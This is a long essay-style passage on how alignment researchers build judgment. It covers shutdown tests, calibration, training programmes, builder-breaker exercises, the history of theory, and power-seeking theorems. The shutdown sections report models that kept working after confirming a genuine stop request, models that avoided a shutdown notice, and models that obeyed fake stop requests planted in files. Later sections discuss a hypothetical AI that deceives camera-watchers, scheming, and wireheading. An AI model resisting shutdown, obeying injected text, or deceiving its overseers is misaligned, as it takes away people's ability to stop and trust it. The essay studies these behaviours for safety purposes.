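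*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues for a different design, in which an AI's ultimate goal is to be shut down, so that if it escaped control it would turn itself off instead of harming anyone. Such an agent has an incentive to alarm people into pressing the button, as Soares and colleagues warned, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that stops on command, doesn't try to influence the button, and is otherwise competent. It leaves out the 2015 version's requirement that the agent also build the halt command into its successors. Being neutral about its own shutdown wouldn't by itself lead an agent to do this, and it is the part of the 2015 problem that matters most when a series of systems each hand over to the next.

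### What current models do when asked to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and gave seven current models a tool for checking that a request came from the trusted operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of task. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on command-line tasks. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. One explained that it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. Others treated a token-budget warning that explicitly ordered them to stop as a reason to work faster.

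Anthropic's Fable 5 never disobeyed on the command-line tasks when it had the checking tool, and disobeyed 23% of the time without it. But models that readily stop for genuine requests can also stop readily for fake ones. When the team hid fake stop requests in files that the models read during a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32, while Qwen stopped for none.

In the 2015 formal model, the agent observes that the programmers have pressed the button. A real agent reads a message that anyone might have written, so it needs some way of telling who sent it. A reviewer who knew only the formal problem could easily miss this. The tests, however, measure only whether a model stops. A reviewer who knew the 2015 requirements would notice that the tests don't measure whether the model would try to avoid receiving the request, or would leave a shutdown command out of software it wrote.

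Theory can also make a result look more alarming than it is. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which a notice warned models solving maths problems that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the thirteen models found a way to carry on in 88% to 95% of runs. A team at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions completely removed the effect in three leading models, which suggests that the models were mostly unsure which instruction took priority. A reader who had learned that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself might instead have seen the original result as confirmation of that theory.

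### Idealized agents and real networks

Nobody builds AI systems that act only on proofs, and a language model has no utility function that a programmer could edit. Critics of agent foundations add that engineers routinely prove useful facts about real programs, even though no method works for every program. Löb's theorem might likewise rule out a general guarantee without ruling out useful ones. A system clever enough to redesign itself might also solve the problem without help.

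Defenders of the research reply that a system may become able to improve itself before it can judge the risks as people would want, and that ordinary reasoning isn't reliable enough for very long chains. If a system made a billion changes to itself, and each had an independent chance of ruining its goals, that chance would have to be about one in a hundred billion for the goals to survive with 99% probability. This is a good argument for proof if systems ever change themselves that often with nobody checking. It is much weaker for a company that produces a few new models a year and tests each one.

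Some current systems modify themselves, and their developers choose among the modifications by testing. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier methods kept the versions with the best benchmark scores, on the assumption that these would produce the best descendants. Wang and colleagues found by experiment, without needing Löb's theorem, that an agent's score and its potential for further improvement often don't match. Their result is about ability, not safety, but it supports the theorists' general point that a good test result for one version may not carry over to its descendants.

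Some researchers share the theorists' worry that methods found by trial and error will stop working on more capable systems, but would put the effort into a science of deep learning instead. They argue that assuming more about future AI lets researchers prove or test more, but makes it more likely that an assumption will turn out false. In their view, experiments on today's language models assume too much, while agent foundations assumes little more than that future systems will be agents of some kind. They recommend assuming that future systems will be neural networks and looking for regularities that hold for networks in general.

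Supporters of this approach can point to some results. In one line of work, researchers removed most of a trained network, reset the rest to its original values and trained it again. It performed about as well as the full network at around 20% of the size. Other work suggests that networks learn skills in separate pieces, starting with the most useful. If that is right, networks are unlikely to acquire a small, general core of intelligence suddenly and late in training, because something so useful would have come early. That would give less reason to fear that a sudden jump in ability will break existing safeguards. Supporters admit that other researchers dispute some of these findings, and that the approach can't determine what goal an ideal AI should have.

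The theorists' best answer is that human values have to survive both the arrival of very capable networks and whatever those networks build, which might be a hand-written search program or something trained in a completely different way. A reviewer may be unable to infer anything about such a system from how today's networks learn. Theorists also say they study ideal agents mainly because the mathematics of realistic ones doesn't exist yet. *Embedded Agency* was a step towards realism because its agents are part of the world they act on.

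The answer is sound, but it applies only when a system hands over to a different kind of system. Until then, each successor is another network, and the science of deep learning can study what training preserves by training networks and examining the results. But a regularity about gradient descent doesn't show whether an agent that writes its successor's training code would choose to keep an inconvenient safeguard.

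### What a reviewer can ask

Suppose an AI-written paper reports that a new model stopped in all 1,000 shutdown tests, and recommends letting the model help train its successor. A reviewer who had read the 2015 paper could ask whether any test allowed the model to delegate work or write software that would outlast it, and whether keeping that software easy to shut down made the model's task slower or harder. A model that includes a halt command when doing so takes no extra time might leave it out to save an hour. The reviewer could also ask whether the model had a chance to influence the decision to stop it, and whether anyone planned to test the successor.

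The shutdown problem was a good way to find these good questions, because Soares and colleagues could see what went wrong with an agent that nobody was able to build. But an engineer who has had to track down programs that a stopped agent left running might ask some of them too. The questions take little time to learn, since the building-site example needs only simple arithmetic. Löb's theorem takes far more effort and gives a reviewer of today's systems little more than a caution that a model's approval of a successor that reasons as it does isn't an independent check.

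Theory helps the reviewer much less with the answers. If the researchers replied that the model keeps the halt command as long as it slows the work by less than 2%, the reviewer would need to know whether 2% is enough. Soares and colleagues asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour, but left the question open. Thorstad's complaint about the safety tax shows that researchers still disagree about what such behaviour is worth.

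## How judgment is trained and calibrated

A reviewer can learn what to ask about a shutdown test in an afternoon, but learning to judge the answers takes much longer. Most of the evidence about how people learn to judge well comes from other professions.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgments went wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions often served them well, such as firefighting commanders. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

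Firefighting meets both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. The commanders Klein studied usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem, instead of comparing several options. Similarly, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular babies and found cues that were not yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings at another hospital and wrote a course to teach new nurses the early signs.

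Stock-picking isn't regular enough to train good judgment. If public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting seems to have the same problem, since Philip Tetlock found after fifteen years of research that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

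An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein write that confidence often depends much more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is, so people become too sure of conclusions that rest on flimsy, repetitive evidence. Ten reassuring papers that share one assumption could easily have this effect. Success at one part of a job can also produce unjustified confidence in another part. An auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at spotting fraud.

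Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, whereas a reviewer can spend days checking a paper step by step. But the reviewer still has to use judgment for some steps, such as deciding whether a model organism resembles the real system, because no calculation will settle them.

### Seeing the principle in a problem

Experts also notice different things from beginners. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compared eight advanced doctoral students in physics with eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person grouped 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without working them out on paper.

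The two groups made about the same number of piles. The undergraduates sorted the problems by the objects in them, with labels such as "rotational things" and "blocks on inclined planes". The doctoral students grouped problems that the same law would solve, such as the conservation of energy, even when they looked nothing alike. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

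Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which similar-looking situations required different laws. Two were identical except for the question at the end. One undergraduate sorted entirely by appearance and labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although solving them mainly required conservation of momentum. A graduate student misplaced four of the 20 problems, and a professor misplaced one.

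These were small groups. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the exercise with three introductory classes and reported contrasting findings. After taking a course, students in another sorting study grouped problems more as experts do, so instruction can apparently teach people to notice principles.

Probably the best psychological argument for theoretical training is that it can help people recognize the same problem in results that look unrelated. Suppose one paper reports that a model says "I'm not sure" more often, and another reports that a coding agent passes more tests. If the model merely learned the phrase and the agent edited its tests, both are cases of the causal form of Goodhart's law, and a reviewer who knows it could notice this quickly.

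However, physicists agree on their laws because experiments have confirmed them, and physics students practise on problems with known answers, while alignment researchers don't agree on which concepts to use for sorting problems. A student can also learn the vocabulary without the skill. A reviewer who applies the label "deceptive alignment" to every model that misbehaves is acting much like the undergraduate who saw the word "energy".

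### Feedback from critics and feedback from models

Theorists get excellent feedback on their proofs, because a proof either works or has a gap that other people can find. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions that lists mathematicians, along with chess masters and livestock judges, among those who develop real expertise. A theorist can therefore become very good at telling whether a theorem about agents is true.

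Theorists get no feedback from proofs about whether a real AI system resembles the agents in the theorem. They rely mainly on critics for that feedback, and those critics may share their assumptions. Like the auditors, theorists could become overconfident about real systems because their confidence about proofs is well founded.

Experimenters often find out within days whether a model behaved as they expected. This teaches them a lot about current models, although Betley and colleagues' results show that those models can still surprise researchers. But if a future system can recognise tests and has a reason to mislead its testers, cues that worked on earlier models may stop working. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar risk for financial professionals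 and intelligence analysts, who can become overconfident because they get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but little on long-term ones.

Either kind of researcher can, like the typhoid doctor, cause the results that seem to confirm their judgment. An experimenter who trains models to pass an honesty test and then judges the training by the same test will see improvement whether or not the models become more honest. Theorists who persuade everyone that an approach is hopeless will see it produce nothing, because nobody works on it.

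### How many predictions it takes

In Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky, experienced statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic experiments. They chose badly when they followed their intuitions, even though they knew the relevant rules. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead. Calibration is also worth calculating rather than judging by intuition.

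Suppose a reviewer claims to be 90% sure of each verdict. The reviewer might really be right 90% of the time, or might be overconfident and right only 70% of the time. Over *n* independent verdicts, the share that prove correct varies around its true value *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). We want at most a 5% chance of failing a calibrated reviewer and at most a 5% chance of passing an overconfident one. In the usual bell-curve approximation, the pass mark must then be 1.645 standard deviations below 0.9 and 1.645 above 0.7, so

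1.645 × (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.7 × 0.3)) / √*n* = 0.2.

This gives *n* ≈ 39, with a pass mark of about 32 correct verdicts.

A weather forecaster who makes one prediction a day could collect 39 results in under six weeks. An experimenter who writes down a prediction before each run might need a few months. But someone who judges whether new models are scheming, at five models a year, would need almost eight years, assuming people eventually learned the truth about each one.

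Smaller differences take longer to detect. Telling 90% accuracy from 80% takes about 133 verdicts. For safety assessments, the important difference may be between a 1% and a 5% rate of scheming among the models a reviewer approves. Telling these rates apart takes about 180 approved models, and by then a reviewer with the 5% rate would have approved nine scheming models on average.

Verdicts that depend on the same assumptions are worth less. If every pair of results has a correlation of *r*, then *n* verdicts are worth only as much as

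*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 39 verdicts are worth about 8, and no number of verdicts is ever worth more than 10. This is a problem for a theorist whose predictions all follow from one view of what agents are, and for an experimenter who has tested only one family of models.

### Builders and breakers

Theorists know they lack feedback, and some have designed exercises to make up for it. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) notes that young scientists normally develop research taste by repeatedly testing their ideas against reality. People who study the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, mostly can't do this because the technology doesn't exist yet. The exercise instead has them propose a plan for avoiding disaster, look for a fatal flaw, repair the plan and start again.

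In the exercise's worked example, the builder proposes an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and never acts, so that it has no reason to work against people. The breaker asks what anyone would do with it. If, six months later, a less careful company builds an AI that does act, the oracle hasn't prevented anything. The builder then suggests training the oracle to predict whether a given research programme would end in catastrophe and to advise on how to persuade other companies to stop, and the breaker attacks that plan too. Participants are supposed to rely on their own understanding and ignore what famous researchers think, but to show their plans to other people when they can't find any more objections themselves.

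Nate Soares proposed a narrower version in which one player describes how an AI could behave well in training and badly in use, and the other describes a training example that would have corrected it. The first player wins if the second has to invent very unlikely training data. The second can win by forcing the first to claim that the AI learned an unnatural concept.

The names "builder" and "breaker" come from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras will show. If somebody tampers with the cameras, a terrible outcome might look fine on screen even though the AI knows what happened. The builder might suggest training the AI on questions whose answers people already know. The breaker replies that the AI could learn to say whatever a person watching the screen would believe. Those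 answers would be correct in every case people can check, so the training couldn't distinguish this AI from an honest one.

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, treats the exercise as a cooperative game in which the two players guard against different errors. In the earlier example of the 100 research proposals, a breaker practises rejecting the flawed ones and a builder practises keeping the sound ones. Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions could be false before the case for a plan fails. For example, if three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, one argument still holds when any one assumption is false.

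The game can also help players frame the problem better. They may notice that they keep using words such as "agent" and "values" without being able to define them exactly. Demski thinks theorists should work on defining these terms, and that noticing them is one way to decide which concepts deserve mathematical study.

Some work in psychology supports this kind of practice. Kahneman and Klein both recommend the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. People can think of more criticisms when they are told the failure is certain. Kahneman and Klein also note that fire commanders learn partly by imagining fires and talking about them. But unlike the commanders, who have also seen real fires, people playing builder-breaker have never seen a superintelligent AI defeat a safety plan.

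Unlike a chess game, a builder-breaker game has no result that scores the players. If a breaker's objection sounds convincing but would never matter in practice, the players may not find out. The game could therefore make people less overconfident about plans but more overconfident about objections.

According to Demski, readers of alignment research often come away thinking that researchers confidently predict "wireheading", in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. He says these readers mistake a breaker's objection for a forecast. The breaker claims only that rewards can't rule out an AI that wants to control them. A student who misses this difference will be badly calibrated even if every argument they have learned is valid.

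A commenter on Demski's post objected that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". For example, if developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond, a breaker might say that the AI will come to care about the reward process itself, and conclude that simple reinforcement learning can't work. The commenter preferred to ask which training settings make this happen, and thought that current experiments could substantially reduce the uncertainty. Demski replied that a builder is free to make this argument, and that players who give up on a plan too soon may be playing badly.

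A story about two imaginary researchers raises the same issue. Alice spends months on ARC's problem, realises she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends as long on AI safety via debate, gets some small experimental results, and feels he is making progress. The story implies that Alice has learned more. A critic replied that worst-case objections don't rule out partial solutions. If everyone had treated debate as hopeless, Akbir Khan and colleagues would never have run the experiments in which debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. The critic still wanted more people to learn builder-breaker, so that they could turn its arguments into experiments on advanced models.

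### The AFFINE seminar

In April and May 2026, about thirty people spent a month studying alignment theory at a château near Prague. The call for applications, AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, offered newcomers a deep understanding of large parts of the problem. The organizers thought the field was neglecting the alignment of superintelligent systems in favour of monitoring and steering much weaker ones. They told applicants to expect a full month of learning, explaining and debating instead of trying to produce new research. Bagiński and Roberts announced in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* that the organizers had added an online version because so many people applied.

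The organizers justify this training partly by what they expect AI to automate first. AI is improving fastest at well-specified problems with easily checked solutions, such as coding and technical mathematics. The organizers expect it to be much worse at deciding how to frame a problem when nobody agrees on the basic concepts. Progress would then depend on people who can find the right questions and understand the subject well enough to evaluate what AI produces.

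Even if the skill becomes scarce, that doesn't show anyone knows how to teach it. A reviewer needs to both find good questions and recognise bad answers, which are different skills.

Participants learned mostly from one another. They used an app to list topics they were willing to explain, and arranged one-to-one lessons. AFFINE's request for further funding describes talks and workshops on four days a week and sessions organized by participants on two others. Mentors spoke on subjects such as Goodhart's law and problems with expected utility theory. The organizers came to think that whiteboard discussions were the most valuable part.

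Teaching a peer gives quick feedback about whether an explanation makes sense, and a good question can expose a gap in the teacher's understanding. Teaching gives much less feedback about whether the explanation is true, because two people who have read the same papers can clearly explain a mistaken idea to each other.

The organizers had trouble persuading people that nobody would judge them on output. Participants kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. One participant recalled approvingly that, halfway through, the organizers gathered everyone and told them to stop concentrating on visible results. That advice may have helped people think more freely, but outsiders could use visible results to check whether the thinking is any good.

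The organizers report that participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average, its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. These are self-reports, and the organizers had no comparison group and didn't test anyone's judgment. A high rating for the effect on participants' models doesn't show that the models became more accurate, because someone persuaded of something false might give the same rating. The organizers say that the numbers don't matter and that they can't measure how freely people learned to think. When they applied for funding, they still planned to follow up with the first participants, and they have scheduled a second seminar for January.

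As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

### What experimental programmes teach

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, ran in London from late May to late June 2026, and 26 people completed it. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent one week on the internals of language models, one on reinforcement learning, one on evaluations, and a final week on their own projects. They built a version of GPT-2 from scratch and reproduced results from important papers. The evaluations week also covered threat modelling, so the course wasn't purely technical.

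Much of this resembles the practice that made the physicists Chi and colleagues studied good at physics. When participants reproduce a published result, they know roughly what they should find, and they can easily tell whether a reinforcement-learning agent is learning. They therefore get frequent, clear feedback, mostly on whether they can build and measure things correctly.

ARENA also relied on self-ratings, but collected them before and after the course. Average confidence in building one standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and self-rated competence in language-model evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3. These ratings are easier to interpret than AFFINE's because they concern tasks that somebody could ask participants to do. But they don't show whether participants would notice when an evaluation measures the wrong thing.

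The programme's own figures show how much self-ratings can depend on whom people compare themselves with. This group came from ARENA's largest pool of applicants and was its most academically senior, yet it initially rated itself lower than the previous group had in several subjects. ARENA suggests that doctoral students from other fields were more aware of how much they had to learn, not that they were less able. If so, a confident beginner and a cautious expert could give themselves the same score.

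High satisfaction scores aren't evidence that either kind of training is better. The previous group at ARENA rated its enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, and the 2026 summer group gave 8.8. People seem to enjoy spending a month with others who share their interests, whether the work is theoretical or experimental.

One of the three goals in an earlier ARENA report was to help participants form their own views about different approaches to alignment. ARENA's four success criteria for 2026 are recruiting strong participants, teaching machine-learning skills, connecting people with the field, and speeding up their careers. Participants may still learn to judge research directions, but ARENA no longer lists this as a separate criterion.

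### Jobs, papers and a possible test

Other programmes publish figures on what their participants do afterwards. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. NeurIPS accepted half the papers from LASR's spring 2025 group. These are real achievements, but NeurIPS reviewers judge whether work deserves publication, so acceptance is weak evidence that a paper's authors could spot a misleading paper by someone else.

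In a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, a large fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, respondents most often said that improved research or technical skill had helped them (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). Only 123 people took part, and according to an analysis of the survey, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The analysis does not measure judgment separately.

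A better test wouldn't be hard to design. Before and after the course, organizers could describe experiments whose results participants haven't seen, then ask them to predict the results and say how confident they are. Betley and colleagues similarly asked researchers how surprising various results would be. ARENA turned away more than 500 applicants this year, so there are plenty of people for a comparison group, and choosing at random among equally qualified applicants would make the comparison fair. If theorists and experimenters then answered the same questions, organizers could see which training improved calibration more, and whether a mixture of the two worked better than either alone.

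The results would still depend on which questions the organizers chose. Experimenters would probably be better at predicting how a current model responds to fine-tuning, because they have practised on very similar cases. Theorists might be better at finding a hidden assumption in an argument. A test can score people only on questions with known answers, so it would be weaker evidence of how well they judge claims about systems that nobody has built yet.

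## The record of theory developed without experiments

Without results from a test like that, people who argue about theoretical training usually turn to the history of science. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, describes his research without experiments in *Agent foundations* (2025). He writes that when people ask what experiments he plans, it feels as if they were asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He reads mathematics books, paces around thinking, and tries to state and prove theorems.

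He can't experiment on powerful agents because nobody has built one, and building one to learn from it would be far too dangerous. He doesn't think today's models show the phenomenon he wants to understand, and he argues that more data wouldn't help him anyway. Chemists needed experiments because everyday observation fits too many theories of matter. With AI, he argues, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out what follows from them. He compares his questions to unproved conjectures, whose answers already follow from the axioms. He also has decades of observations of agents from living among people.

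Altair makes this claim only about agent foundations. He thinks experiments suit researchers asking other questions, such as how existing models are dangerous, so his post doesn't support the broader claim that experiments can't build judgment about alignment.

One reader argued in a comment on the post that for every simple model that captures a complicated system, a huge number of similar-looking models fail, and that proving theorems can't show which ones work. People and current AI models are both somewhat like agents, so a theory of agency should apply to them to some extent. If it doesn't, it may not apply to the first powerful AI either. Researchers also lack basic data on how far the systems they want to align behave like agents. The reader concluded that approaches without feedback from the world "almost universally fail".

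Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant things like training networks, not every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he expected it might take a few more. This is a fair defence of the research, since nobody can test a half-formed definition. It is a weaker defence of theory as training for students, because a student could spend those years on it without learning whether it was improving their judgment of real systems.

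Theorists can sometimes get feedback sooner. Another commenter had predicted that language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at approximating an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours short ones. Experiments apparently confirmed this. The commenter called the connection to theory very loose, but the prediction was about current models and experiments could have shown it to be wrong.

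### What earlier theorists already knew

According to a popular story, someone asked Albert Einstein what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity. He said he would have felt sorry for the Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky likes this story as an example of a theorist who knew he was right before the test. Altair's critic calls it a single case that people remember because it turned out well.

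Einstein had a good deal of evidence by then. Careful experiments had shown that different materials fall at the same rate, which was his starting point. Astronomers had also known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts by slightly more than Newton's theory could explain, and by 1915 they put the excess at about 43 arcseconds a century. Einstein's equations gave that figure without any number adjusted to fit it. A reviewer could have had some confidence in the theory four years before the eclipse.

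In 1911 Einstein predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, roughly half the value given by his finished theory of general relativity. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to measure the bending during an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War stopped them. Good measurements would have contradicted his prediction. He later found the right value by improving the theory, without any eclipse data. The episode shows that a theorist can achieve a lot alone, but also that an incomplete theory can be convincing.

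Physicists who believed in the aether had data to support it. Light produces interference patterns, as waves do, and every other wave they knew travelled through something. Polarization showed that light vibrates sideways, which seemed to require a medium as stiff as a solid that planets could still move through freely. James Clerk Maxwell used mechanical models of the aether to develop his equations of electromagnetism. Physicists later dropped the aether but kept the equations. A reviewer in 1870 could have checked Maxwell's mathematics, found it sound, and still been wrong about what it described.

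Altair prefers to compare his field to the theory of computation. Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to help build better machines, but a commenter recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics. The problem, posed by David Hilbert, was whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements of logic are provable. Altair welcomed the comment.

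Turing started from something familiar to everyone, a person calculating with pencil and paper, and broke the work into tiny steps, such as reading a symbol, writing one, and moving along the page. Alonzo Church had independently defined computability in a very different way, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover the same functions. This agreement was good evidence that they had found the right concept, and it required no experiments. Researchers in agent foundations don't yet have an equivalent because, as Altair says, they are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

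Altair doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation. Archimedes had seen people calculate, but he lacked the experience that would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done it, because they had seen designs for such machines. The difficulty for Altair is that today's theorists might be more like Archimedes. They have spent their lives among human agents, but the right concepts may come from working closely with artificial ones.

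Claude Shannon's theory of information (1948) is probably a better example of what theory can do that experiments can't. Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, where engineers had been trying to measure information since the 1920s. He also used published tables of how often letters occur in English. One of his results gives the highest rate *C*, in bits per second, at which a noisy channel can carry messages with as few errors as one likes:

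*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies the channel carries, *S* the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. A line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Engineers could have tested codes for ever without learning that no code would beat this limit. But to apply the formula they still had to measure the noise, and check that it was the kind the theorem assumes.

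Altair also mentions the nuclear physicists, who got nuclear reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try. They had done many experiments beforehand. Before the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's group built about thirty piles of uranium and graphite that were too small to sustain one. In 1944, measurements on small samples of reactor-produced plutonium showed that it fissioned spontaneously too often for the planned bomb design to work. Los Alamos changed the design and tested the new one the next summer. The physicists could learn about a bomb from samples far too small to explode because the bomb would use the same material. Alignment researchers disagree about whether today's models are similarly informative about a superintelligence.

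Another commenter defended theory by listing many more ideas that began with thought, including several of Galileo's concepts. The commenter pointed out that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that the few successes of theory were very valuable. Altair's critic replied that those theories succeeded because scientists tested them, corrected them and discarded the bad ones. The examples above mostly support the critic. But they also show that theorists didn't always have to run the experiments themselves, because old data or someone else's measurements were sometimes enough to test a theory.

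### Tidy subjects and messy ones

Physics and computation may be unusually easy to describe with simple mathematics. In an older discussion that Altair's critic quotes, someone imagines two groups studying the planets. One looks for a simple rule and tries circles, while the other says nature is too complicated for simple rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover how planets move. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that the second group would do better if the question were what makes people happy or which start-ups succeed.

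Ngo has since changed his mind. He now works on agent foundations and thinks researchers should treat several social subjects much more like physics. He argues that motion and life also seemed too messy for a simple theory before Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin, so people can't easily tell whether a subject is messy or they just don't understand it yet. This is a good reason to keep looking for a theory of agency, but it doesn't justify looking without data. Newton had Johannes Kepler's laws, which Kepler derived from Tycho Brahe's decades of observations, and Darwin had his voyage on the *Beagle* and the experience of animal breeders.

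A commenter partly persuaded by Altair suggested that agency might resemble biology more than computation. Biologists noticed that an animal's energy use rises more slowly than its weight, roughly as weight to the power of three quarters. Geoffrey West and colleagues later explained this with a mathematical model of how bodies distribute resources. Without the measurements, they might not have known there was anything to explain.

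### Whether good engineering needs theory first

Wentworth makes a more practical case for theory in *The Plan*, where he argues that trial and error rarely works well unless theory has already narrowed down what to try. He studies the abstractions that different minds would share, partly so that people can find the concepts inside an AI and direct the AI towards good ones.

Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows. Before long, only the gas's total energy, volume and number of molecules help an observer predict its behavior. This would be equally true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, which is why Wentworth can get feedback from ordinary physical systems. That feedback is better than most theorists get, but it tests whether the mathematics describes gases, not whether it describes what an AI has learned.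 He says he understands the AI side of the problem less well.

Steam engines are a common counterexample to Wentworth's view of engineering, because people used them for more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics. But James Watt's friend Joseph Black had already measured how much heat it takes to turn water into steam, which helped to explain why older engines wasted so much fuel. Black was an experimenter, so the example supports a mixture of measurement, theory and building.

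Deep learning is a harder case for Wentworth. A researcher who was a graduate student at MIT around 2000 recalls that his laboratory dismissed neural networks. Yann LeCun showed the group impressive results, but when they tried to reproduce his work, their networks wouldn't train. They preferred methods that were easier to train and had better theory behind them, and each advantage seemed to confirm the other. About ten years later, faster hardware and other researchers' results showed how wrong they had been. They were capable and their theorems were correct, but their theory made them worse at recognising a promising direction.

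A commenter on *The Plan* thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to very general principles, a mistake Francis Bacon had criticised in Aristotle's followers. The commenter felt that Wentworth's theory didn't distinguish a particular object, such as one tree, from the concept of a tree, a distinction taught in introductory courses on meaning in language. They recommended studying many individual words in detail and generalising slowly. Another commenter compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy.

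Aristotle's physics also illustrates a problem for experimenters. It is a fairly good approximation for objects moving through air or water, which are nearly all the objects people handle, but it is wrong in a vacuum. Someone whose ideas about AI come only from current models could similarly be right about all of those models but wrong about the next generation.

Wentworth also considers singular learning theory, or something like it, a necessary foundation. The basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of a neural network. Another commenter objected that real training moves through the settings in small steps, so it matters whether a solution can be learned gradually. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts. If none of them helps until all are in place, the training time grows exponentially with 1,000. If the network can learn the parts in useful groups of at most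 50, it grows exponentially with 50. A theory that leaves out the small steps can't distinguish a skill that networks will learn from one they will practically never learn. The commenter hadn't fully worked out the mathematics or tested the argument, but still thought the basic theory was useful as a first lesson.

### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known theorems about AI risk began with an informal worry. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so many different agents might try to acquire or protect them. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues tried to make part of it precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

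Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to one outcome, or right, where it can choose between two. Each outcome has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a one in three chance of being the best, so going right is best in two thirds of cases. With *n* outcomes on the right, the proportion is *n*/(*n* + 1). If the outcome on the left is being shut down and there are 99 outcomes on the right, avoiding shutdown is best in 99% of cases.

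Turner and colleagues didn't need to assume independent rewards. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and four of those put the largest reward on the right. The general theorem compares two sets of possible futures. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

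They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

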